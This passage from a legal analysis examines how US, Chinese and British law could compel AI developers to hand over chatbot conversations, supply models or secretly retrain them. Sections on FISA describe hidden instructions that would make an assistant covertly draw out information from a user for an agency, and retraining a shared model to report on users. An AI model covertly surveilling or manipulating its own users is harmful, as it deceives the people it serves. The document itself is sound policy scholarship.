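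The FBI relied on the Wiretap Act, which covers criminal investigations, but the act's rule on assistance is very close to FISA's. The judges accepted that the law could oblige the company to help, because it served the driver and had the technical means to listen. But they ruled two to one against the government. While the FBI was listening, the driver could not use the system normally, and someone who pressed the emergency button would not have reached the company's operators. The majority held that shutting down a service completely can't count as "a minimum of interference". The dissenting judge thought the phrase required only that interference be kept as low as the eavesdropping allowed.

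The company won because the surveillance stopped its product from working properly, though people sometimes remember the case as a victory for privacy. If the emergency button had worked while the FBI listened, the company's objection would have failed. An AI assistant can send a recording to an agency and still answer every question, so its developer could not rely on that objection. The Ninth Circuit's decision also doesn't bind the FISA Court, though that court might find the reasoning persuasive.

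A bolder order might require the assistant to get the scientist to say more, for example by asking where she met a contact. This would not require retraining, because developers routinely give a model written instructions that the user doesn't see, and they could add some for one account. A developer would have a decent argument that surveillance means capturing what she says anyway, so questions that prompt her to say more are not "necessary" to it. The developer could also argue that an assistant secretly working for someone else is no longer the service she signed up for. That argument is weaker, because the Ninth Circuit considered whether the system's functions worked, not whose interests it served. No published ruling supports either argument.

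This kind of help would also be riskier for the agency than copying. The hidden instructions are part of the text the model reads, so the model might refuse to follow them or reveal them to the scientist.

### Changing the model for everyone

A developer can limit hidden instructions to one account, but the same model weights usually serve millions of users. If the developer retrained the model to report on the scientist, every other user would get the altered version too.

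The minimum-interference rule would do little to protect those other users, because in both parts of FISA it mentions only the service that the provider gives the target. A better objection to retraining the shared model is that FISA authorizes help with surveillance of specified targets. Retraining is also hard to call "necessary" when the developer could copy one person's conversations instead. A model trained to report anybody who discussed a certain subject would have no individual target, so a judge could not make the findings that a traditional order requires. Under Section 702, it would conflict with the ban on targeting people in the United States, and probably with the ban on "abouts" collection.

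FISA provides no basis for ordering a developer to make its model favour one party or write faulty code for certain customers, because neither change would acquire foreign intelligence.

It is less clear whether an order could require the developer to send only the scientist's requests to a separate, retrained copy of the model. The government would call this technical assistance. The developer would reply that helping with surveillance does not include building a new product, and it could add that simpler methods were available. The government's case would be strongest if the assistant ran entirely on her device, because the developer would then have no conversations on its servers to copy.

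If officials used FISA to demand any of these changes from a developer, its lawyers would have strong grounds to contest most of them. They would have to do so in the FISA Court, and the outcome could stay secret for months or years. If the court accepted an unexpectedly broad reading of "assistance", other developers might not learn of it until they received similar orders.

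## The Defense Production Act: ordering a company to supply a model

The government can use FISA to force a company to help with surveillance, but an agency that wants a frontier model for its own use would need a different law. The most likely one is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later administrations have used it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

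Three of the act's original seven titles remain in force. Title I lets the president direct what companies supply and to whom, Title III provides money for companies that expand production, and Title VII includes a power to demand information. An order to supply a model would fall under Title I. The order would not have to be for the armed forces, because the act's definition of national defense, which the Congressional Research Service quotes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), also includes homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure.

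### Priority, forced acceptance and allocation

The main section of Title I, the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the president three powers:

1. Priority: he can require a company to perform national defense contracts before any others.
2. Forced acceptance: to secure that priority, he can make anyone he finds "capable" of performing such a contract accept it.
3. Allocation: he can decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, if he thinks national defense requires it.

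The first two powers do not cover employment contracts, so the president could use them to order a developer to supply a model but not to make a particular engineer work on it.

The government uses its priority power every day, and Rozenshtein notes that agencies regularly rely on it to buy software and IT services. Allocation is much rarer. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but James Baker, the former military appeals judge, has documented how little it used the power afterwards. It has since begun to use it more. Both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the pandemic. In August 2026 the Commerce Department ordered American companies to sell all their tungsten scrap and shredded battery material to US buyers for a year, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains. Companies can ask for exceptions, according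 to another law firm, Pillsbury (2026). The order shows that officials are willing to use allocation outside a war or a pandemic, but it redirects scrap that companies already sell rather than making anyone produce something new.

Before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The president must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". President Trump published such findings for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020.

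The Congressional Research Service describes the findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the text requires them only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An agency that wants a model for itself is not controlling who else can buy it, and a model that runs on the developer's servers is arguably a service rather than a material. So the president could probably order a model without first declaring it scarce.

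### Rated orders and the grounds for refusing one

A contract or order that has priority under Title I is called a rated order. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019). Rated orders come in two grades, DX and DO. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over ordinary business. Each order must carry a signature and a statement that it is a rated order for national defense. The company must accept or reject a DO order in writing within 15 working days, and a DX order within 10. If it refuses, it must give reasons. In an emergency, it may have as little as six hours to respond.

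Several grounds for refusal could help an AI developer:

- The buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service. This is the natural answer to a demand for retraining. A developer that sells access only through its own servers could also use it to refuse to hand over the weights.
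- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. This might cover a model that a developer has built but not released.

All three grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could override them for a particular order. The company would then have to argue that the order exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the government's online edition of these rules, also lists procedures for exceptions and appeals. Rozenshtein quoted the first two grounds unchanged in February 2026, but the eCFR records changes to the rules in July 2026, so a developer would need to check that the 2019 wording still holds.

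The rules also forbid a company from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or from imposing different terms. A developer that holds every customer to the same usage policy would meet this requirement. If it had waived part of the policy for one customer, officials could demand the same waiver.

Anyone who willfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. The fine would be trivial for a large developer, but the prospect of prison might make an executive more likely to comply. Section 4557, on liability for compliance with invalid regulations (U.S. Code, 2023), shields companies from damages and penalties for what they did to comply, even if a court later strikes the order down. As with FISA's immunity, a company that receives a doubtful order is legally safer if it obeys.

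### Demands for information

Title VII gives the president a milder power to investigate companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, he can issue subpoenas, require reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony if he considers this necessary to administer the act. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure no government agency already has adequate data. The maximum penalties for refusing are the same as under Title I.

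President Biden applied this power to AI in a 2023 executive order, which his successor rescinded. The order required AI companies to report on their training activities, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Rozenshtein thinks the precedent helps both the government and companies that resist it. A company would struggle to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, but it could point out that describing a model to the government is a much lighter burden than supplying one. Some Republicans called even the reporting rules overreach.

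An agency might try to get users' conversations under Title VII, which lets it inspect records. It would have trouble explaining why it needed the conversations to administer a law about industrial supply.

### The same model, sooner or on different terms

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept his terms. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth claimed that the act could force Anthropic to supply its technology as the Pentagon wanted. Rozenshtein explains that whether Hegseth was right depends on what the government would demand.

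The Act applies most straightforwardly to faster access. If Anthropic's servers were busy, a rated order would move the Pentagon's requests to the front of the queue, and other customers would wait longer. Nobody in the dispute questioned the government's power to require this. The usage policy would still apply, and the company could still watch for misuse if the model ran on its own servers.

The Pentagon more likely wanted Claude without the contractual limits it had originally agreed to. In January, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

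The government would say it was asking for the same product, with the same weights and abilities, under a different contract. It could place a rated order and have the Commerce Department override Anthropic's right to insist on its usual terms. Or it could use the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers no one Claude without them. On that view, the government wants a new product. The company could add that allocation means deciding who gets a supply and how much, so the word "conditions" does not let the president rewrite the seller's contract.

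Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analysed how the DPA applies to AI, thought that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees but suspects that the broad allocation language favours the government. That seems right, because the limits in a usage policy are promises by the customer, which Anthropic could drop without changing any code.

### A retrained model

Retraining is a harder case because it is unclear whether the DPA can make a company produce something it does not already sell. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe it can. The Act's text gives them some support, since it requires only that the president find a company "capable" of performing the contract, and Anthropic is plainly capable of retraining Claude.

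Baker himself thinks the agencies read too much into the law. He argues that if Congress had meant to allow this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." The wording on forced acceptance supports his view. The president may use that power "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and it is hard to see how a company could give priority to a product that doesn't exist. The Commerce Department's rules also support him, since by default they let companies refuse orders for items they do not supply.

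The government could also argue that retraining is a service under the act, which defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubts that a court would agree, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a vast new power. The Supreme Court had just used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could fairly reply that Congress wrote the DPA to let presidents direct industry, and that an order to one company about one model is much smaller than a tariff on the world's trade. But the doctrine becomes a bigger obstacle the further a demand goes beyond priority for existing goods, and retraining is about as far as a demand to an AI developer can go.

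The company could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. It could argue that training a model involves editorial choices, so an order to remove Claude's resistance to mass surveillance would compel Anthropic to express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that principle goes. Legal scholars disagree about whether the principle covers training AI models.

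The speech argument might be weaker if only cleared officials could use the retrained model, because nobody would mistake its answers for the company's opinions. Anthropic could respond that the order still forced its staff to write and select the training material. Courts have not settled these questions, so a developer objecting to retraining would have a better case on the wording of the DPA than on free speech.

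### Apple and the FBI

Rozenshtein's closest analogy for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple unlock iPhones. In the best-known case, the FBI could not get past the passcode on an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the phone's protections against repeated guessing. Apple refused and explained why in an open letter to its customers. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the request, so no appeals court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

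In a separate New York case, a magistrate judge sided with Apple. He concluded that Congress had deliberately withheld the power the government wanted him to use.

Both cases arose under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. That law fills gaps in procedure and, unlike the DPA, contains no general power to make companies produce things. Rozenshtein therefore expects the government to have a stronger legal position against an AI developer than the FBI had against Apple, though he thinks judges may still balk at making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

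Some of Apple's other arguments would apply to AI developers. Apple warned that the unlocking software could endanger every iPhone owner if it leaked, and a developer could say much the same about a frontier model without its safeguards. Apple also argued that an order to write code was compelled speech, but the California case ended before the court ruled on that.

Apple's campaign depended on the order being public. A developer that received a DPA order might not be able to appeal to its customers this way, though the DPA itself would not prevent it from doing so.

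### Whether the order would be secret

Neither the U.S. Code section that creates the Title I powers nor the rules on accepting and rejecting rated orders contain an equivalent of the gag in an NSL or the duty of secrecy in a FISA order. Title VII has a confidentiality rule, but it protects the information a company hands over and does not stop the company from revealing that it received a demand. None of the act's section headings mentions a ban on disclosure by recipients.

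Enforcement is more open too. If a company refused, the president could, under the U.S. Code, ask an ordinary federal court to order compliance. The company could also ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days. Unlike FISA Court proceedings, these are public unless the judge seals them.

Secrecy would therefore have to come from other rules. Officials could classify the order or the work it required. People with security clearances sign agreements not to reveal classified information and can face prosecution if they do. Defense contracts may also forbid a supplier to discuss the work without permission. A developer that already works on classified networks probably has staff and contracts bound by such restrictions, so it could handle a secret order with little change to its business. A developer with no cleared staff would be harder to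 approach, because officials would have to arrange clearances before showing anyone the details.

The government might try to use the DPA to impose secrecy on a developer that had not agreed to it, either by forcing the company to accept a contract with a confidentiality clause or by calling silence one of the "conditions" of an allocation. The company could object that secrecy is not among its usual terms of sale. It would also have a strong First Amendment argument. The Ninth Circuit upheld the NSL gag partly because Congress had provided for prompt review by a judge. The DPA has no such procedure for gags, so a court would have less reason to uphold a gag that officials had devised themselves.

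Even without a gag, the public would not necessarily hear of every order. The pandemic and scrap-metal measures became public because they set rules for many companies at once. A rated order to a single supplier passes only between the buyer and that supplier, and the government routinely places such orders without announcing them. An interagency committee must report to Congress each year on the use of Title I, but its report could easily come too late to stop misuse.

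Even a widely reported order might not help outsiders detect misuse. The DPA obliges a company to supply a model but does not authorize an agency to break other laws with it. If the Pentagon obtained Claude without a usage policy and ran it on a classified network, the public could read the full order and still not know what the model was doing.

### The December 2026 deadline

Title I, like most of the DPA, is temporary. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026. On September 2, the president signed a stopgap spending act, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 2004 of that act moved the DPA's expiry to December 11, 2026. Unless Congress acts again, the president will lose his Title I powers on that date.

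A lapse would probably be short. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. During a lapse, the government could still prosecute a company that had defied an order before the lapse began, and the protection for companies that comply does not expire. The Title VII power to demand information continues, by its own wording, for two years after the act ends.

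A longer renewal before the House, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would extend the law to September 30, 2031. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The bill would limit the president's use of Title I to addressing a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Currently, he needs only to decide that an order would promote national defense.

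The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict how presidents use Title I. The restriction may be slight, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency and dozens of past declarations remain in force. But the law requires the president to publish each declaration, so an order to an AI developer would at least have to rest on a publicly declared emergency.

Other parts of the bill are more relevant to detection. It would stop the president from using Title VII to obtain sensitive personal information, which should rule out most demands for chatbot conversations. Agencies would have to submit a full list of their Title I actions every year, and officials would build a dashboard of everything the government does under the DPA. The dashboard would help outsiders only if they could read it and it included classified orders.

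## China's National Intelligence Law and the laws around it

China's National Intelligence Law covers in a few broad sentences much of what American law splits among several statutes, each of which limits what officials may ask for. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed it on June 27, 2017, as one of a series of security laws under Xi Jinping. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) describes a shift from "defense" to "offense". Earlier laws mostly required companies to guard against foreign spies, while this one required them to help China's own.

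### The duty to help and stay quiet

Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in Tanner's translation. They must also protect any secrets they know about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. These agencies are the state security organs and the intelligence branches of the police and military.

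The secrecy clause works like a nondisclosure order that covers everyone in advance. Unlike the gag order attached to a US national security letter, it doesn't require an official to certify that disclosure would cause harm, and it has no end date. It also doesn't mention a right to consult a lawyer.

The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) then gives the agencies more specific powers:

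- Article 15 allows covert technical surveillance once officials have followed strict approval procedures, which it leaves to other state rules.
- Article 16 lets officers with approval and credentials enter restricted places, question people, and inspect or take files.
- Article 17 lets them use or requisition an organization's vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and install equipment there. Afterwards they must return what they took, pay for its use and compensate for any losses.

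An AI developer's stored conversations are plainly files that officers could inspect. Live monitoring fits the powers to conduct surveillance and install equipment, and a data centre is arguably a building they could requisition. The National Intelligence Law does not mention supplying or retraining a model. Officials would have to treat those as "needed support, assistance, and cooperation" under Article 14, a phrase the law does not define. Under FISA, an American developer could object that retraining isn't necessary for surveillance. A Chinese developer could object that retraining isn't "needed", but this would be harder to argue because the law doesn't define the "intelligence work" that the help is meant to support.

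Article 22 also gives the agencies a reason to want AI. It requires them to use science and technology to sift and analyse intelligence better, and language models do this work well.

Anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The penalties for leaking state secrets about intelligence work are similar. Tanner points out that the law neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from failing to help.

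On paper, the law limits what intelligence agencies can do. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organizations. Article 27 lets anyone report an agency that exceeds its powers, requires the authority receiving the complaint to investigate promptly, and forbids retaliation. But Tanner thinks companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. The law also has no procedure for suspending an improper demand during a review, so a developer might have to retrain its model before its complaint is resolved.

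### What the neighbouring laws add

The Cybersecurity Law gives officials a more direct route to technical help. Article 30 requires network operators to provide "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies for lawful national security work or criminal investigations (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one is a network operator, so a chatbot company would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that the law doesn't cover it.

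Network operators must also keep logs for at least six months. Services for instant messaging or publishing information must verify their users' real identities. Where that rule applies, police would rarely need anything like an NSL to find out who was behind an account, because the company must already have verified the user's identity.

The law also penalizes network operators that withhold technical support from the police or state security, according to a translation hosted by NIAID, a US medical research institute that tracks foreign regulations. Under the 2016 version, companies faced fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $74,000), and the managers responsible faced smaller ones.

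According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 raised fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties and extended the law's reach abroad. They also added an article on AI that provides for state support for research and computing infrastructure and for closer monitoring of risks, but creates no new duty to help intelligence agencies.

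The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. Officials must follow an approval procedure, but the law does not require a judge's approval. Another article forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. A developer that keeps its records of a secret demand in China would therefore break Chinese law by giving them to a foreign court without that permission.

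Two older laws also impose a duty to help, according to China Justice Observer's summaries of them. The National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and organizations to provide facilities and support to state security, the police and the military, and to keep confidential any state secrets they learn. Under the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law, people "may not refuse" to give evidence in an espionage investigation.

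The 2023 revision matters more for anyone thinking of exposing an order. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) extends espionage beyond state secrets to illegally providing any document or data related to national security. An engineer who told a foreign journalist about a secret demand might now face an espionage charge even if no one had classified the demand. China's secrecy rules have also expanded. NKK (2025), a Swedish research centre on China, describes a newer category called work secrets, which covers information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if released.

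These laws also affect what counts as government-directed misuse. Tanner notes that intelligence work under the 2017 law includes protecting the governing regime and almost any other national interest. If officials used a model to monitor the Communist Party's critics, they might not break any Chinese law or evade any check it sets up, but many outsiders would still call it abuse.

China requires some changes to models openly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI oblige public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer that trains its model to avoid certain political subjects is following a published regulation. The rules also require developers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

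### Could a Chinese developer refuse?

The dispute over these laws began when several governments were considering excluding Huawei, a telecoms company, from their phone networks. Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, asked other lawyers about the opinion's main claims.

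Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers officials to demand a backdoor, a hidden route into a system. It also argued that agents could not make a company act against its legitimate interests, and that the law did not extend to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries or their staff. Chinese officials made a similar argument. Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organizations must assist intelligence work at home but said China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad.

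The Cybersecurity Law partly supports this reading. It forbids providers from installing malicious programs and requires them to tell users about functions that collect their information. An AI developer told to plant a hidden behaviour could cite both rules, but the state would also decide whether they applied to something its own agencies had asked for.

Huawei said that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed the opinion. Clifford Chance thought the analysis sound but said it was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, a critique from Sinopsis, a group that studies China's influence in Europe, also objects that one of the opinion's authors belonged to the Communist Party. It adds that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment and prison. The opinion could still be right, but a Chinese law firm would find it hard to publish the opposite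 conclusion, so outsiders should not give the opinion much weight as independent advice.

Tanner reads the law as imposing a broad duty on companies. Samantha Hoffman and Elsa Kania, two researchers on Chinese security policy, read it together with the Counter-Espionage Law and reached much the same view in a 2018 article for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Some lawyers in China agree, including Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, who told Yang that Huawei "cannot refuse".

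Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, thinks foreigners make too much of Article 7. In a 2024 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, he doubts that the drafters meant to make companies actively gather or share information. The law punishes obstruction but attaches no penalty to Article 7. The words "according to law" may also make other statutes apply, including the one that protects personal information. Daum takes Article 11, which concerns harmful conduct with foreign links, as the best clue to what "intelligence work" means. Even so, he accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from security officials.

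Daum's reading of the intelligence law's wording is more convincing, but his point about penalties doesn't help AI developers much, because the Cybersecurity Law punishes network operators for refusing technical support. Article 11 of the intelligence law may also restrict officials less than it seems to. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* cites December 2017 regulations that suggest a broad view of who threatens national security, including people accused of distorting facts.

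Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, wrote more than ten pages against the Zhong Lun opinion. In a note reproduced in a blog post on *Huawei*, he calls the opinion unconvincing, though he mentions that a colleague, Jacques deLisle, largely supported the company. His broader objection is that the party and the state can pressure a company whatever the statutes permit, and that no court would protect it. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that a company that refused would face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister".

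The party also has a presence inside many companies. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, has an internal party committee, according to *TikTok's Identity Crisis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). The party's constitution requires such committees to carry out the party's policies, but no regulation specifies what they do.

If Clarke is right, it is odd that Beijing passes so many of these laws. *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking* (Rao, 2025) treats this as a puzzle and notes that parts of the system closely resemble American institutions. Sinopsis suggests that Beijing passes the laws so officials can handle routine cases by fixed procedures, without the party stepping in each time. If so, the text matters in routine cases but would not restrain the state in an important one.

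The four readings lead to different predictions about what would happen if an agency told a Chinese developer to retrain its model in secret and the developer wanted to refuse.

| Reading | What the developer could expect |
|---|---|
| Broad duty (Tanner, Hoffman and Kania) | Refusal breaks the law, and officials may treat it as obstruction |
| Limited duty (Zhong Lun, Chinese officials) | The developer may refuse a change that harms its lawful interests |
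| Text overrated (Daum) | The intelligence law sets no clear penalty for merely declining, but resisting a direct request is still hard |
| Leverage (Clarke) | Officials can punish the developer through other means, whatever the law permits |

A known refusal would help settle the matter, but Yang found no public example of a company resisting such a request, short of leaving China. A Zhong Lun spokesperson replied that such cases are rare, so the lack of a precedent is normal. Companies sometimes resist other parts of the state. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a government-backed credit agency. That dispute was over commercially valuable data, so it is weak evidence of how either company would respond to the Ministry of State Security.

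### What American institutions made of the law

In 2020 the FCC upheld its finding that Huawei was a security threat. It relied on Chinese laws that oblige companies to cooperate, but also on the Chinese government's "general non-adherence to the law in any event" (FCC 2020). The second argument weakens the first, because if the government ignores its own laws, the wording of Article 7 is poor evidence of what a company will do.

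DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024), a study from an American research group, described Beijing as having a unique legal and extra-legal ability to compel access to data or changes to a product. American law can also compel access to data, so if China is unique, it must be mainly because of its extra-legal power and its ability to compel changes to products.

The US Supreme Court accepted in *TikTok v. Garland*, decided on January 17, 2025, that Chinese law requires ByteDance to "assist or cooperate" with the Chinese government's intelligence work. Congress had passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it, and TikTok challenged the law on free speech grounds. The Court unanimously upheld the law because it considered the risk to the data of 170 million American users enough to justify it.

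TikTok argued that China was unlikely to force it to hand over that data, since China had more efficient ways to spy. The Court replied that the government did not have to wait for this to happen, because officials had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. In the appeals court, the government had acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

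The Court considered whether Congress could act on the risk, so its ruling settles less about China than people often suppose. It did not hear expert witnesses on Article 7, and it did not find that Beijing had ever sent ByteDance an order about American users. The government also submitted classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see. The Court declined to consider that evidence, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased with this decision.

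The same reasoning would cover most Chinese AI developers. They collect more revealing material than a video app does, since users tell chatbots about their work, health and plans. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, also warns American companies with offices in China that the laws may compel their Chinese employees to assist.

### DeepSeek and other accused developers

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, a strong model with open weights, meaning that anyone could download and run it. Claims about its ties to the state soon followed. These claims mix up the company's legal duty to help the state, help it may have given willingly, and secret orders.

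The legal duty is the easiest point to establish. DeepSeek is a Chinese organization and a network operator, and in early 2025 its privacy policy told users that it stored their data on servers in China. The authorities can require it to produce that data under any reading of the law except perhaps the narrowest.

There is some evidence of where DeepSeek users' data went, but it doesn't show that the Chinese state received it. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a cloud company owned by ByteDance without their consent. DeepSeek said it had used the company to improve security and the user interface, and it stopped the transfers. Feroot, a Canadian security firm, found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company. Researchers who tested logins in North America saw no such transfer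 but could not rule it out for other users. In an April 2025 report, the US House committee on competition with China nevertheless presented the China Mobile link as part of a pipeline to the Chinese government.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official went further, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations and had shared user information with the surveillance authorities. The official also said that the company had appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the Chinese military and its suppliers. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Earlier that year, when other governments restricted the app, China's foreign ministry said that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. That denial covers only illegal collection and storage, and the Chinese laws in dispute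 make a great deal of collection legal.

Outsiders can check procurement records, and Reuters later found military tenders that called for DeepSeek's models. But the models' weights are public, so an army unit can download and run them without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. The tenders therefore don't prove that the company cooperated. The claim about users' data would be much more serious if true, but its only source is one anonymous official from a rival government.

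Other developers have faced similar accusations. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, saying it had helped modernize the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, supplied the Chinese military with customer data and with technical help against American targets. Alibaba called the claims false, and the newspaper could not verify them.

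Even if these accusations are true, they might describe ordinary business or patriotic cooperation. Article 12 of the intelligence law lets agencies form cooperative relationships with organizations and entrust work to them, so they can hire a willing developer without invoking the duty to assist. Officials can also apply informal pressure. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems then delayed the model. Three people told the newspaper about it, so news of state pressure on a Chinese developer can leak, at least when the pressure concerns chips.

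No secret order to a Chinese AI developer has become public. The government may not issue such orders, it may not need to because developers help willingly, or its secrecy rules may have kept the orders hidden. Outsiders cannot currently tell which explanation is correct.

### How the American system differs

The Chinese and American duties to assist look fairly similar on paper, since FISA's wording is also broad. The two countries differ more in what surrounds the duty.

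Chinese intelligence agencies need approval only under the state's own procedures, whereas a traditional FISA order needs a judge's approval. The difference is smaller for Section 702, where no judge reviews individual targets, and very small for NSLs.

The two systems differ more clearly in the right to challenge a demand. CREDO and Cloudflare took the FBI to court, and although the gag law survived, their case produced published opinions. Microsoft won an appeal against an American demand for data stored in Dublin. A partner at a Chinese law firm contrasted that case with the situation in China, telling Yang that "China does not have such a litigation path". After Microsoft's win, Congress changed the law to require companies to produce data stored overseas, so a victory in an American court may not last, but the litigation did make the government argue for the power in public.

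American companies publish the number of national security demands they receive in broad ranges. These ranges reveal little about a single year, but they would show if the number jumped into the thousands. China publishes no count of demands under Article 14, and its intelligence law does not provide for companies to publish their own counts.

Reporters Without Borders, a group that campaigns for journalists, ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. In one of the best-documented cases of a company helping Chinese investigators, Yahoo gave them information about the account of Shi Tao, a journalist. In 2004 Shi had emailed a foreign website a description of the party's instructions to his newspaper on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2005. People outside China learned of Yahoo's part because the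 judgment listed the company's information as evidence.

Shi's case predates the National Intelligence Law by twelve years, which supports the view that the law codified an existing practice. It also shows that Chinese court records can reveal compelled assistance. An intelligence operation that never leads to a trial would leave no court record, and Shi's sentence could deter a reporter who heard of the operation from writing about it.

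For these reasons, the lack of a Chinese scandal over a secretly altered model is weak evidence that no model has been altered this way. The American record is also incomplete, but many more people in the United States, including judges and members of Congress, could lawfully expose misuse.

### What open weights change

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers release the weights of many of their models, which the leading American companies mostly don't do. A researcher abroad can run one of these models on a private machine, give it any prompt and examine its internal workings without permission from anyone in China, and no Chinese gag order can bind the researcher. Researchers have already tested DeepSeek's models for behaviour that political words might trigger.

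Running the model privately also prevents the most likely kind of secret help, which is copying or handing over users' conversations. If a company in Paris hosts R1 on machines that aren't connected to the developer's servers, the developer has none of the company's prompts to hand over under Article 7.

None of this applies to a person who uses DeepSeek's own app. The app sends conversations to the company's servers, and outsiders can't see who reads them there. They also can't confirm that the service runs the same weights as the public download, or see what hidden instructions and filters the company has added. If officials ordered a change, DeepSeek could apply it to the hosted version alone, or just to certain accounts, without altering the published weights.

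## Britain and Australia: laws that openly allow orders to build a capability

It is unclear whether American law lets the government make a company change its product and keep the change secret. British and Australian law explicitly allow such orders, called technical capability notices, within limits, and forbid the company to reveal them. There is no public evidence that either country has issued one to an AI developer, but Britain issued one to Apple, and that order became public.

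### How a British notice works

The power comes from section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. Keenan and Basri (2026), two legal scholars at University College London, explain in *The Ticker Tape* that a notice under this section obliges a telecommunications operator to build and maintain the means of helping with later warrants. That can include the means to remove encryption that the operator has applied. The notice itself does not authorize surveillance. A notice can also require a company abroad to do things outside Britain.

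A notice normally goes through three stages:

1. The Home Secretary consults the company and considers how many users the notice would affect, whether the company can technically comply, and what it would cost.
2. The Home Secretary decides that the notice is necessary to secure the capability, and that its demands are proportionate to the aim.
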